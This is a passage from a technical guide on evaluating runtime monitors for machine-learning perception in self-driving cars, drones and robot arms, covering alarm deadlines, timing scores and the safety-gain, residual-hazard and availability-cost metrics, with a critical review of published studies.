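If the detector misses the obstacle from 45 metres away, the car has 21.75 metres to spare. It covers that distance in 1.45 seconds, which is the time available for detecting the failure. The table shows the car's progress when the alarm comes at the last useful moment, assuming a lag of 0.1 seconds for the decision and 0.2 seconds for the brakes.

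| | Time since the failure started | Distance to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The failure starts | 0 s | 45 m |
| Last useful alarm (the action deadline) | 1.45 s | 23.25 m |
| The software has chosen to brake | 1.55 s | 21.75 m |
| The brakes reach full force | 1.75 s | 18.75 m |
| The car stands still | 4.25 s | 0 m |

If the detector starts missing the obstacle only at 30 metres, the time available falls to 0.45 seconds. A five-frame persistence filter takes about that long. At 10 frames a second, the first flagged frame arrives up to 0.1 seconds after the failure starts, and the fifth arrives 0.4 seconds after the first. The filtered alarm might therefore come too late even if the monitor flags every frame of the failure.

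For a distance $R$, a speed $v$, a lag $t_{\text{lag}}$ and a deceleration $a$, the time available is

$$T = \frac{R}{v} - t_{\text{lag}} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

Small changes in speed or braking have a large effect on it.

| Speed | Braking | Time available from 45 m | Time available from 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6 m/s² | 3.37 s | 1.87 s |
| 15 m/s | 6 m/s² | 1.45 s | 0.45 s |
| 15 m/s | 3 m/s² (gentle braking or a slippery road) | 0.20 s | none |
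| 20 m/s | 6 m/s² | 0.28 s | none |

The alarm's deadline therefore depends on the fallback. A team that replaces hard braking with a gentler stop has to check whether the monitor is still fast enough. At 15 m/s, the car reaches an obstacle 45 metres away in three seconds, so if the fallback is a human driver who needs four seconds to take over, no alarm can help in any of these cases except possibly the slowest.

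For an obstacle that moves away at a constant speed, the closing speed replaces $v$. The evaluator must take the distance from the annotated true positions, because the vehicle's own object list does not contain the missed obstacle.

An alarm after the deadline can still reduce the harm. In the 30-metre case, an alarm after 0.7 seconds comes a quarter of a second too late, but the car hits the obstacle at 6.7 m/s instead of 15 m/s, with about a fifth of the energy. The evaluator should report late alarms separately, with the impact speed, and not count them as prevented collisions.

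Cheng and colleagues leave hardware faults to ISO 26262, the international safety standard for faults in vehicle electronics. The standard defines a fault-tolerant time interval, which is close to the calculation above. It is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism responds, and the vehicle has to detect and handle the fault within that time. For the obstacle missed from 45 metres, the corresponding interval is 3.0 seconds, after which the car would hit the obstacle at full speed.

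For a moving vehicle, the calculation should subtract distances rather than times, which here leaves 1.45 seconds for detection. Subtracting the 2.8 seconds that the lag and the braking take would leave only 0.2 seconds. That figure is too low because braking slows the car and so postpones the collision.

### Count only alarms that leave time to brake

Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) scored alarms against a deadline of this kind in *Dual Stress*. Their monitor measures how hard a controller has to work to avoid a collision rather than monitoring perception, but the scoring method would work just as well for a perception monitor.

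The controller plans 1.1 seconds ahead and looks for the steering and acceleration that minimize an objective function while keeping a set distance from every other car. For each distance limit, the calculation also produces a multiplier, which indicates how much the objective function's value would fall if the limit were slightly looser. A large multiplier means the other car is hard to avoid. The monitor adds up the multipliers and raises an alarm when the sum, called dual stress, passes a threshold.

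For comparison, Chahine and colleagues built a set of 15 conventional detectors. Twelve predict how close the other cars will come, and the other three use the rate at which the predicted clearance shrinks, the time to collision and the braking required. The set raised an alarm whenever any of the 15 did. Both the set and the monitor under test were allowed false alarms in at most 10% of the scenarios without a close encounter. In each simulated scenario, a one-tenth-scale car drives through crossing traffic with six other cars. The team tuned the thresholds on 500 scenarios and fixed them before running 2,000 new ones.

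The deadline is the last control step at which braking alone can still prevent the collision, and an alarm counts only if it comes at least 0.1 seconds earlier. Of the 2,000 scenarios, 316 ended in a collision. In 309 of these, braking could still have helped after the first step.

| Who warned in time? | Collisions | Share of the 309 |
|---|---|---|
| Dual stress | 213 | 69% |
| The 15 conventional detectors | 146 | 47% |
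| Both | 128 | 41% |
| At least one of the two | 231 | 75% |
| Neither | 78 | 25% |

The last row shows how much a deadline can change a result. Each of those 78 collisions had an alarm, but the first alarm typically came just 0.05 seconds after the deadline. Without the deadline, the two monitors together would have had an event recall of 100% instead of 75%.

The ranking also depends on how much time the fallback needs. Dual stress warned of more collisions than the conventional detectors for every required warning time up to about 0.45 seconds. The two were level at around 0.5 seconds, and the conventional detectors were better at giving very early warnings. A vehicle whose brakes respond half a second more slowly might therefore need a conventional detector instead.

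The false-alarm budget makes the comparison fair, but it allows many false alarms. A car that met one harmless crossing situation a minute and raised an alarm in 10% of them would raise 6 false alarms an hour, as many as the example vehicle.

Chahine and colleagues also tested whether braking in response to the alarms would prevent collisions. They re-ran the 85 scenarios in which only dual stress had warned in time, applied the full brakes from the moment of the alarm and changed nothing else. The car avoided the collision in 82 of them, which is good evidence that the deadline for a timely alarm is realistic.

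This result is weaker evidence that the alarms themselves prevented the collisions. The experiment has no control arm in which the car brakes equally hard at moments without an alarm, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. A collision in crossing traffic requires two cars to reach the same spot at the same time, so braking at almost any earlier moment might prevent many such collisions. If braking at arbitrary moments had avoided 70 of the 85 collisions, the timing of the alarms would account for only 12 more. The simulated traffic also moved at constant speed without reacting to the car, and the monitor received accurate positions rather than the output of a real perception system.

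When Chahine and colleagues delayed every measurement by 0.1 seconds, the number of collisions that braking could have prevented rose from 309 to 969.

### Time from alarm to collision

A simpler measure is the time between the first alarm and the collision. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) reports this time for a perception monitor that predates the work on relative scenario risk. The monitor compares the lists of obstacles from the camera, lidar, radar and sensor-fusion software. If two lists disagree about an area that both sensors cover, a test fails, and the monitor uses the pattern of failed tests to infer which component is probably wrong.

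In a driving simulator test, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The paper compares this with the 1.4 seconds the car would have needed to stop, travelling at 8.43 m/s and braking at 6 m/s². The actual margin was larger than that comparison suggests. By the formula above, with the same 0.3-second lag, the deadline was only about 1.0 second before the collision, so the alarm came roughly six seconds before the deadline.

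But the alarm stopped as the car approached, because the deer left the radar's field of view and the camera and lidar both missed it. The remaining lists matched, so there was no alarm until the deer came back into the radar's view. If the fallback releases the brakes whenever an alarm ends, the car could speed up again towards the deer. The time of the first alarm is meaningful only if the alarm, or the fallback's response to it, lasts until the manoeuvre is complete.

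Antonante and colleagues then ran the scenario ten times at different times of day and in different weather. The average time from alarm to collision was 7.54 seconds, at an average speed of 6.16 m/s, and there were no false alarms. The monitor can evidently give ample warning of this failure, but ten versions of one scene cannot establish how often it would do so for other failures.

The average warning time is also a poor summary when a monitor misses some failures. Suppose two monitors are tested on the same ten failures at 15 m/s, where the alarm must come at least 1.55 seconds before the collision. Monitor A raises an alarm 8 seconds before five of the collisions and misses the other five. Monitor B raises an alarm 3 seconds before all ten. The average over detected failures is 8 seconds for A and 3 seconds for B, but B leaves time to brake in all ten cases and A in only five.

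If A's developers then get it to detect the remaining five failures 2 seconds before the collision, its average warning time drops from 8 seconds to 5. The monitor looks worse, although it now warns of every failure in time. The average can also hide late alarms. Four alarms 5 seconds before a collision and one alarm half a second before it average 4.1 seconds, which suggests that all five came early enough.

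### Windows before a simulated failure

Some researchers avoid averages by fixing a period in which the alarm has to come. Stocco and Calzana did this for SelfOracle, their driving-simulator monitor discussed in the previous section. They reserved the last 50 frames before each crash or road departure, a little over four seconds, for the fallback to react. The monitor had to raise its alarm in the 30 frames before that, about three seconds. They also excluded up to 60 frames after each failure, while the car recovered.

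An alarm therefore counts as correct only if it comes roughly four to seven seconds before the failure. An alarm nine seconds before the failure falls in a normal window and counts as false. An alarm three seconds before the failure does not count as a detection, although a car at 30 mph with the brakes assumed above would need only 1.4 seconds to stop. This strict rule guarantees that every counted alarm leaves the fallback a known amount of time.

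Stocco and Calzana expected detection to become harder as they moved the window further from the failure, but it hardly did, even at about six seconds. They suspect this is because the test tracks had fairly high levels of rain, fog, snow or darkness throughout, so some alarms may have been responses to these conditions rather than to an approaching crash. They recommend treating the six-second result with care.

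In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) compared SelfOracle with monitors that measure a driving network's uncertainty. They looked for alarms at one, two and three seconds before each failure, rather than in a single window. The most accurate monitor on average runs 50 separately trained copies of the network and raises an alarm when their steering commands differ too much.

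| Cause of the failures | Monitor | Recall at 1 s | Recall at 2 s | Recall at 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or darkness | SelfOracle | 100% | 96% | 89% |
| | 50 networks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Milder weather | SelfOracle | 98% | 91% | 62% |
| | 50 networks | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Faulty driving network, sunny weather | SelfOracle | 82% | 49% | 41% |
| | 50 networks | 100% | 97% | 81% |

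Reporting recall at several distances is clearly better than reporting a single figure. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in which three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph, so the last column is the safest basis for a decision. In that column, the 50 networks had a recall of 84%, averaged over the three causes. The overall average of 94% includes alarms one second before the failure, which would be too late for a car that needs 1.4 seconds.

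The weather rows have the same problem as the original SelfOracle test. Grewal and colleagues counted false alarms only on sunny laps, so an alarm that stayed on whenever it snowed would score 100% in every column with no false alarms. The faulty-network rows test timing better because those drives were also in sunshine. In those rows, SelfOracle's recall halves between one and three seconds, which a result for only one window would not show.

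### Timing scores for robot policies

Researchers who work on robot arms have developed scores that combine timing and accuracy. The arm follows a policy, a network that turns camera images into movements. A trial ends when the arm completes its task or runs out of time, and the monitor has to predict any failure before then.

The simplest timing score is normalized detection time, the time of the first alarm divided by the maximum length of a trial. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) averages it over the failed trials that the monitor flagged, and explains that it is misleading alone because a monitor that raises an alarm at the first step of every trial gets a perfect score of 0. In the paper's tests, the method with the lowest average detection time, 0.09, also raised false alarms in 76% of the successful trials. Accuracy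 alone is misleading too, because a monitor can score well by waiting until the outcome is obvious.

Their alternative is timestep-wise accuracy. It starts from balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of successful trials without an alarm, but a detected failure earns $1-d$ points instead of 1, where $d$ is its normalized detection time. With $N$ failed trials, the score is

$$\text{TWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{detected}} (1-d_i) + \text{share of successes without an alarm}\right]$$

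A monitor scores 0.5 if it always raises an alarm immediately, if it never raises one, or if it identifies every failure perfectly but only at the last moment. Römer and colleagues report an average of 0.65 for their own method, which is the highest in their comparison but only modestly better than these useless strategies.

*Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses all three scores to evaluate a monitor that estimates how uncertain a trained policy is about its next movements. On nine simulated tasks, the better of the monitor's two versions reached a timestep-wise accuracy of 0.643, an accuracy of 0.794 and a detection time of 0.474, the best results among methods that need only one trained policy. The detection time is a fraction of a simulated trial and excludes computing time, but this version takes 1.85 seconds per decision on a powerful graphics processor.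 A car at 15 m/s would travel 28 metres in that time, more than its stopping distance. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues consider the extra computation justified where missing a failure is worse than deciding more slowly, but the robot must be able to wait for the result.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) includes missed failures when it averages detection time. Its penalized detection time is the normalized time of the first alarm. A missed failure counts as 1, on the assumption that someone will notice it when the trial ends. The paper calculates this measure for every threshold, plots it against precision and takes the area under the best points. The result, AUCPDT, is lower for monitors that are earlier and more precise.

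AUCPDT can reverse a ranking that ignores time. In one set of simulated tasks, an existing monitor, STAC, had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 1.00, compared with 0.94 for VLA-FAIL. But STAC's alarms came later, so its AUCPDT was 0.31, worse than VLA-FAIL's 0.18. VLA-FAIL also adds only one to three milliseconds to each decision. Like AUROC, AUCPDT averages over thresholds, so it does not show how well the monitor performs at the threshold it will use. It also depends on precision, so it changes with the proportion of test trials that fail.

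At a single threshold, timestep-wise accuracy and penalized detection time measure timing in the same way, because a missed failure earns 0 points in the first and counts as a detection time of 1 in the second. Both metrics weight every moment saved equally. For example, suppose that in each of ten failed trials the arm is about to knock over a glass, the last chance to stop it comes 60% of the way through the trial, and none of the monitors raises false alarms.

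- Monitor A raises an alarm at 10% of the trial in five cases and misses the other five.
- Monitor B raises an alarm at 50% in all ten.
- Monitor C raises an alarm at 30% in five cases and at 65% in the other five.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized detection time (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| Timestep-wise accuracy (higher is better) | 0.725 | 0.75 | 0.763 |
| Penalized detection time (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
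| Glasses saved | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Only monitor B saves every glass, but none of the three scores ranks it first. Normalized detection time ranks monitor A first because the score ignores misses. The other two scores rank monitor C first because its very early alarms offset its late ones.

The scores suit many of the tasks researchers designed them for. A robot arm that keeps failing to stack a block wastes time but does no damage, so there is no deadline and an earlier alarm is always somewhat better. Seligmann and colleagues add that the start of such a failure is hard to define when the arm may try again. A car that has failed to detect a pedestrian does have a deadline. If the alarm already comes five seconds before that deadline, making it a second earlier is worth much less than gaining a tenth of a second when the alarm would otherwise come just too late.

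### Report every alarm relative to its deadline

For each hazardous failure of a vehicle, the evaluator should calculate how long before or after the action deadline the alarm came. This is the detection delay minus the time available. Both are measured from the start of the failure, so testers who disagree about when it began will still get the same difference. The full distribution of these differences, with missed failures as a separate group, contains the information that the averages and scores above leave out.

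With an event recall of 90%, the example vehicle's monitor raises an alarm on 90 out of 100 hazardous failures.

| When the alarm comes | Failures |
|---|---|
| More than 2 s before the deadline | 34 |
| 1 to 2 s before | 22 |
| 0.4 to 1 s before | 12 |
| Less than 0.4 s before | 7 |
| Up to 0.5 s after | 9 |
| More than 0.5 s after | 6 |
| Never | 10 |

Only 75 of the alarms are actionable. With 100 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the share that get an actionable alarm is about 66% to 82%. The table also helps predict the effect of changes. A five-frame persistence filter delays every alarm by at least 0.4 seconds, so the seven alarms with less than that to spare would come too late. That would leave at most 68 actionable alarms, and fewer if some failures never have five flagged frames in a row. The same method can predict the effect of a slower computer or slower-responding brakes.

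If the evaluator wants a single typical value, the median over all 100 failures is safer than the mean, because the ten misses can be ranked as later than every alarm without inventing a delay for them. The median lies between 1 and 2 seconds before the deadline.

The evaluator should treat two kinds of case separately. In some recordings, a safety driver takes over before the deadline, so nobody can know whether the monitor would still have raised an alarm in time. In others, the deadline has already passed when the failure starts. No monitor could have helped in those cases, but the failures are still dangerous, so the evaluator should report how many there were.

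Finally, the timing results need the same check against random alarms as event recall. At the example vehicle's alarm rate for rain at night, a random alarm would fall within a given 1.45-second period only about 2% of the time. If any alarm in the minute before a collision counted as a prediction, random alarms would predict 58% of the collisions.

A good comparison shifts the monitor's own alarms in time. The evaluator moves all the alarms from a drive by the same random amount, wrapping any that run past the end around to the start, and counts how many failures the shifted alarms would have caught before the deadline. Repeating this many times gives the result expected from chance, with the same number of alarms, the same bursts and the same weather. A monitor that merely stays on in snow will do about as well with shifted alarms as with its real ones. If the example vehicle's shifted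 alarms caught 60 of the 100 failures in time on average, the monitor's timing would account for only 15 of the 75 that its real alarms caught.

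## Score the system with and without the monitor

The example vehicle's monitor raises an alarm in time for 75 of 100 hazardous failures. Whether those alarms make the vehicle safer depends on what the fallback does after each one, and the vehicle also brakes needlessly 6 times an hour. An evaluator can account for both by comparing the same vehicle with and without the monitor. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) expresses this comparison in three numbers: safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost.

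### Two returns and three differences

The calculation starts with two rewards, which the evaluator chooses. The safety reward $r^S$ scores how safe the situation is at one moment, for example −1 if the vehicle is hitting someone and 0 otherwise. The mission reward $r^M$ scores progress, for example 1 while the vehicle is driving and 0 while it stands still. A return adds up the rewards at all the moments that follow a given perception output. For the output $f(x_t)$ at step $t$ of a test run with $T$ steps, the safety return and the mission return are

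$$R^S_f(x_t) = \sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r^S(z_k \mid f(x_t)), \qquad R^M_f(x_t) = \sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r^M(z_k \mid f(x_t))$$

where $z_k$ is the state of the vehicle and its surroundings at step $k$. If the detector misses a pedestrian now and the vehicle hits her two seconds later, the collision lowers the safety return of the miss.

Guerin and colleagues compare the returns of three systems: the bare system with perception $f$, the monitored system $(f,m)$, and an ideal system $f^*$ whose perception is always right. Each metric is an average difference over the situations that the vehicle is likely to meet:

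$$\text{safety gain} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R^S_{(f,m)} - R^S_f\bigr]$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{(f,m)}\bigr]$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R^M_f - R^M_{(f,m)}\bigr]$$

Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard it leaves, and availability cost is the mission performance the vehicle loses. Suppose testers simulate the same 100 ten-minute drives with and without the monitor. They score a collision as −1 and each minute of driving as 1, and calculate the returns from the start of each drive.

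| | Collisions | Average safety return | Average mission return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 20 | −0.20 | 9.0 |
| With the monitor | 8 | −0.08 | 8.0 |
| With perfect perception | 2 | −0.02 | 9.9 |

The safety gain is 0.12, the residual hazard is 0.06, and the availability cost is one minute per drive. When the evaluator adds the first two, the return of the monitored system cancels out:

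$$\text{safety gain} + \text{residual hazard} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R^S_{f^*} - R^S_f\bigr]$$

The sum, 0.18 here, is the hazard that perception errors cause in the unmonitored system. It does not depend on the monitor, so every monitor tested on the same drives must have the same sum. This makes it easy to check published tables for mistakes.

The residual hazard excludes the two collisions that happen even with perfect perception, so the monitored vehicle has eight collisions per 100 drives, not six. Guerin and colleagues assume that a system with perfect perception always acts safely, which would make the two numbers equal. Safety gain is a net figure, so a reduction of 12 collisions could mean that the monitor prevented 12 and caused none, or prevented 15 and caused three by making the vehicle brake suddenly. The evaluator should report both the number of collisions prevented and the number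 caused.

### What the metrics become on recorded frames

A recording shows only what happened without the alarms, so nobody can read the monitored system's return from it. Testers need a substitute, and the usual one is the label of the frame. In this scheme, the safety return is 0 if perception is wrong and the monitor stays silent, and 1 in every other case. The mission return is 0 if perception is right and the monitor raises an alarm, and 1 otherwise. If a share $p$ of the frames contains an error, the three metrics become

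$$\text{safety gain} = p \cdot \text{recall}$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = p\,(1-\text{recall})$$

$$\text{availability cost} = (1-p) \cdot \text{false-positive rate}$$

Dividing the first two by $p$ and the third by $1-p$ gives recall, the miss rate and the false-positive rate. The residual hazard is also the same as the generalized risk on a risk-coverage curve. Anyone who uses recall and the false-positive rate to measure safety is therefore using these returns and making four assumptions, usually without stating them:

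- Every error is equally harmful. Guerin and colleagues object that misreading a 30 speed limit as 20 is much less serious than misreading a stop sign as a 30 limit.
- Every alarm on an error prevents the harm, however late it comes.
- No alarm causes harm.
- A false alarm costs one frame of the mission, however long the vehicle then stands still.

With these returns, even useless alarms produce a safety gain. Guerin and colleagues tested two monitors for an image classifier on small photographs, some with altered lighting. One monitor used the classifier's internal features and had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. The first two figures add up to 0.325, the share of images the classifier got wrong. The monitor therefore flagged 23% of the wrong images (0.074/0.325) and also 23% of the right ones (0.154/0.675), so its alarms contained no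 information about errors. The other monitor used features from a separate network and flagged 57% of the wrong images and 45% of the right ones. Its safety gain was 0.184, but flagging the same number of images at random would have produced most of that gain.

### The pedestrian-braking simulation

Guerin and colleagues then compared frame labels with real outcomes in the CARLA driving simulator. A car drives along a city road, and after a few seconds a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car stops if its object detector reports a pedestrian inside a danger zone in front of it. The monitor raises an alarm when the image loses contrast, as in fog, or when the detector's boxes are inconsistent between frames, such as when a box suddenly appears in front of the car. Any alarm also stops the car.

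They ran the scene 53 times, for up to 220 time steps each, with 12 kinds of image fault such as smoke, sun flare and shifted pixels. They first scored the monitor by frame, counting any missed or invented object as an error. They then scored it by outcome, using collisions with the pedestrian to measure safety and time spent driving to measure mission performance. The last column of the table is the safety gain divided by the sum of safety gain and residual hazard.

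| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 76% |
| By accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 | 50% |

The monitor removes three quarters of the hazard with little downside when scored by frame, but when scored by outcome, it prevents half of the accidents and cuts driving time by 80%.

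The fall in safety gain from 0.187 to 0.075 overstates the difference, because the first figure is a share of frames and the second a share of runs. The last column puts both on the same scale: the monitor caught 76% of errors and prevented 50% of accidents. This difference could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that the monitor is worse at preventing accidents than at catching errors. An accident rate of 15% in 53 runs means eight accidents, of which the monitor prevented four, and the 95% confidence interval for the share prevented is about 16% to 84%.

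The difference in availability cost is far larger, but the rules of the simulation inflate it. A run ends the first time the car brakes, and the car earns no mission reward for the remaining steps. If the car would otherwise have driven for all 220 steps, a false alarm at step 44 removes 80% of its driving time. A real car would usually drive on after a short stop. To see how much this rule matters, suppose the example vehicle's 6 false alarms an hour occur independently and a trip takes 20 minutes.

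| What the vehicle does after a false alarm | Driving time lost |
|---|---|
| Stands still for 10 seconds | about 2% |
| Stands still for one minute | about 10% |
| Ends the trip | 57% |

The monitor is equally good in all three rows, so an availability cost means little unless the evaluator also reports how long a stop lasts.

The simulated brakes make the safety results too favourable. The car stops from one time step to the next, so even an alarm just before a collision prevents it. A real car at 15 m/s would need about a second and a half of warning, so some of the four prevented accidents would probably still have happened. The unmonitored car would also have more accidents, because its own emergency braking is instantaneous in the simulation. Realistic brakes would therefore raise the residual hazard, but they could raise or lower the safety gain. The safety reward also counts only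 collisions with the pedestrian, so it leaves out any rear-end crash after a needless stop.

Guerin and colleagues designed the experiment to demonstrate the metrics, not to find a good monitor. The demonstration succeeds because a team that saw only the frame scores might install this monitor, but would reject it after seeing the outcomes. The experiment's figures should not be used as estimates for a real car.

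### Why rejecting a good landing site is dangerous

A false alarm costs only time in the pedestrian test, but it can cause the harm itself when a drone has to make an emergency landing. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, describe a landing system that works in five steps:

1. The drone takes a picture of the city from a height of about 50 metres, and the software reduces its resolution to save time.
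2. A network labels every pixel as building, road, parked or moving car, tree, low vegetation, person or background.
3. The software looks for landing sites without any roads, cars or buildings and ranks them by safety.
4. The monitor examines the best site at full resolution. If it finds a forbidden pixel, it rejects the site and examines the next one.
5. If the monitor rejects every site, the drone turns off its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

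The last step is risky because the drone may be above a road. A monitor that rejects too many good sites can therefore make the landing more dangerous.

The paper on the three metrics scores this monitor in two ways on 420 images (70 originals and five altered versions of each). The first way measures whether the monitor rejects unsafe sites, and gives a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195. These add up to 1, so they are recall and the miss rate. The second way compares how safe the drone's landing place truly is with and without the monitor. A place with any forbidden pixel scores 0, and safer places score up to 1. The safety gain is then 0.108 and the residual hazard 0.212. The scales differ, but the share of hazard removed still falls from 80% to 34%.

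Suppose the best site is an empty lawn with a score of 1. If the monitor wrongly rejects the lawn and every other site, and the drone comes down on a road, the score drops to 0. The loss is 1 under the second scoring but 0 under the first, which has no penalty for rejecting safe sites.

Guerin and colleagues also tested stricter versions of the monitor in the original drone study. One rejected a site if the network's output for a pixel was uncertain between a safe class and a forbidden one, such as tree and road. Another kept this rule and also ran the network ten times with parts of it randomly switched off, to better estimate its uncertainty. The table shows the results for images with shifted pixels, a type of camera fault.

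| Monitor | Unsafe sites rejected | Safe sites rejected | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-resolution check | 70% | 14% | 0.134 |
| With the uncertainty rule | 81% | 25% | 0.053 |
| With the rule and repeated runs | 82% | 27% | 0.053 |

Recall alone does not predict which monitor leads to safer landings. For this fault, the strictest monitor has the highest recall but less than half the safety gain of the simplest one, so a team that chose by recall would pick the wrong monitor. On images with altered brightness, however, the uncertainty rule raised both recall, from 86% to 93%, and the safety gain, from 0.144 to 0.164.

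The safety gain in this study depends only on the landing site, so it does not count the time spent in the air while the monitor runs. On the images with shifted pixels, the strictest monitor took about 42 seconds per image and the simplest about two. The study warns that a slow decision can increase the risk of a collision or a power failure.

### How later studies use the metrics

Whole systems can be compared with and without the monitor, at least in a simulator. Ferreira and colleagues describe a test with a taxiing aircraft in which the monitors prevented every runway exit that the neural network would have caused. They still list standardised evaluation among the field's open problems.

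Two later studies use the same three metrics but return to scoring single images. Dario and colleagues acknowledge this simplification for their runway monitors. For each monitor, their reported safety gain and residual hazard add up to about 0.202, as they should.

The other study is by Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*. Their monitor learns readable rules about the conditions in which a car's object detector is unreliable, such as a dark city street on a clear night. The rules are fuzzy, meaning that an image can match a condition to a greater or lesser degree. Salvi and colleagues tested the monitor on still images from a public driving dataset and compared it with simpler classifiers and with random alarms. They scored it once for all missed objects and once only for missed cars directly ahead, which they treat as hazardous. The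 second scoring is closer to a harm label, and it gave these results:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain plus residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 | 0.0038 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 | 0.0057 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 | 0.0049 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 | 0.0057 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 | 0.0050 |

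The fuzzy monitor reduces availability by far the least, but its safety gain is zero because it caught none of the hazardous misses. It raised false alarms on 3.2% of the images. Salvi and colleagues conclude that it can improve safety without reducing availability, but these figures do not support that conclusion. They attribute the low gain to having excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable. That is reasonable, because the roughly 2,300 remaining images contained only about 11 hazardous misses. A monitor that flagged 3% of the images at random would have missed all 11 about 70% of the time, so the test is too small to show whether the fuzzy monitor is better than random flagging.

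All five monitors watched the same detector, so the sum in the last column should be the same in every row, but it varies from 0.0038 to 0.0057. For all missed objects, it varies from 0.396 to 0.475. Either the monitors were not scored on the same images or some of the figures are wrong, so small differences between the rows mean little.

Single images also cannot show whether a miss leads to a crash. According to Salvi and colleagues, the car's tracking software drops an object only after nine missed frames in a row, and a crash requires five more. If a detector misses the car ahead in one frame and finds it in the next, the miss does no harm, but the per-image score counts it as hazardous. Measuring the effect on collisions would require continuous video or, better, a simulation in which the car reacts to the alarms.

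In work on robot arms, *RESCUE* (2026) scores monitors by the value of intervening after an alarm and uses conventional detection metrics only as diagnostics.

### Choose the returns and test them

The results depend heavily on the returns, and it is easy to choose bad ones. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions that researchers had used to train self-driving software. Of the nine they could test this way, seven gave a higher score to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked. Their checks work equally well for the returns in a monitor test.

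1. **Reward outcomes.** Count collisions, injuries and delays. A reward for braking after an alarm or for staying in the centre of the lane can favour a vehicle that does those things and still hits people. At least 13 of the 19 publications that Knox and colleagues reviewed rewarded behaviour of this kind.
2. **Include the harm that the fallback can do.** Any outcome missing from the returns counts as harmless, such as a rear-end collision in the pedestrian simulation or the long wait in the drone test. Each harm should count only once, so a collision penalty and a separate repair bill must not both include the same dent.
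3. **Compare pairs of outcomes that people would rank the same way.** The pedestrian simulation's safety reward, as written, is −1 for every time step with a collision. A car that nudges someone at walking pace and stays in contact for five steps would score worse than one that knocks him down in a single step. The drone study treats people in the landing zone as less of a hazard than trees, because the drone descends by parachute and trees may conceal something dangerous. A site full of people scores 0.83 and a wood 0.5. Another operator might well reverse that order.
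4. **Check the size of the weights.** If an evaluator combines safety and mission in one score, Knox and colleagues suggest finding the crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked. Suppose a completed trip scores 1, a parked vehicle 0 and a trip with a collision −100. Driving then breaks even at one collision per 100 completed trips, or about one per 1,000 miles if a trip is 10 miles long. The penalty sounds severe, but it would accept a vehicle that crashes 30 times as often as the example vehicle has a hazardous failure. None of the nine published reward functions required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.
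5. **Fix the returns before the test, like the severity weights for single failures.** All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error. An evaluator who does the same after seeing the results can make almost any monitor look best.

The evaluator should also show how much the result depends on the weights. Suppose that, in 1,000 simulated drives, a vehicle without a monitor hits 40 pedestrians and has no rear-end collisions. Each of two monitors reduces the number of pedestrians hit but causes some rear-end collisions by triggering needless braking. The safety gain below is in units of one pedestrian collision.

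| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian collisions | 10 | 16 |
| Rear-end collisions | 30 | 6 |
| Safety gain if a rear-end collision counts 0.1 | 27 | 23.4 |
| Safety gain if it counts 0.25 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Safety gain if it counts 0.5 | 15 | 21 |

Monitor A is better if a rear-end collision is less than a quarter as bad as hitting a pedestrian, and monitor B is better if it is more than a quarter as bad. Reporting this threshold is more useful than defending one exact weight, because readers only have to decide whether their own weight is above or below it. The evaluator should test the assumptions about the fallback in the same way, for example by repeating the calculation with weaker brakes and with longer stops.

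## Test the monitor with its fallback in the loop

The safety return of a monitored vehicle depends on what happens after each alarm, which testers cannot learn from a recording. Suppose they replay a drive at 30 mph, and the monitor raises an alarm that would have made the example vehicle brake at 6 m/s². The braking vehicle would be 3 metres behind its recorded position after one second and 12 metres behind after two. The later frames show the road from places the vehicle would not yet have reached.

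Slowing the vehicle affects the whole system. From further back, the detector might find the pedestrian it had missed, or a parked van might hide her for longer. The monitor would score different images, so its alarm might end sooner or later than in the replay. The driver behind would have to brake, and the vehicle would reach the next junction later and meet other traffic there. Measuring these effects requires a closed-loop test, which for dangerous situations usually means a simulator.

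### Five versions of the same drives

A low number of collisions with the monitor is hard to interpret alone, because the drives may have been easy or the vehicle may hardly have moved. The evaluator should therefore fix the scenarios, including the weather, the traffic and the random seeds (the numbers that determine a simulator's random choices), and run them in five versions, or arms:

- No monitor: the vehicle always acts on its perception output.
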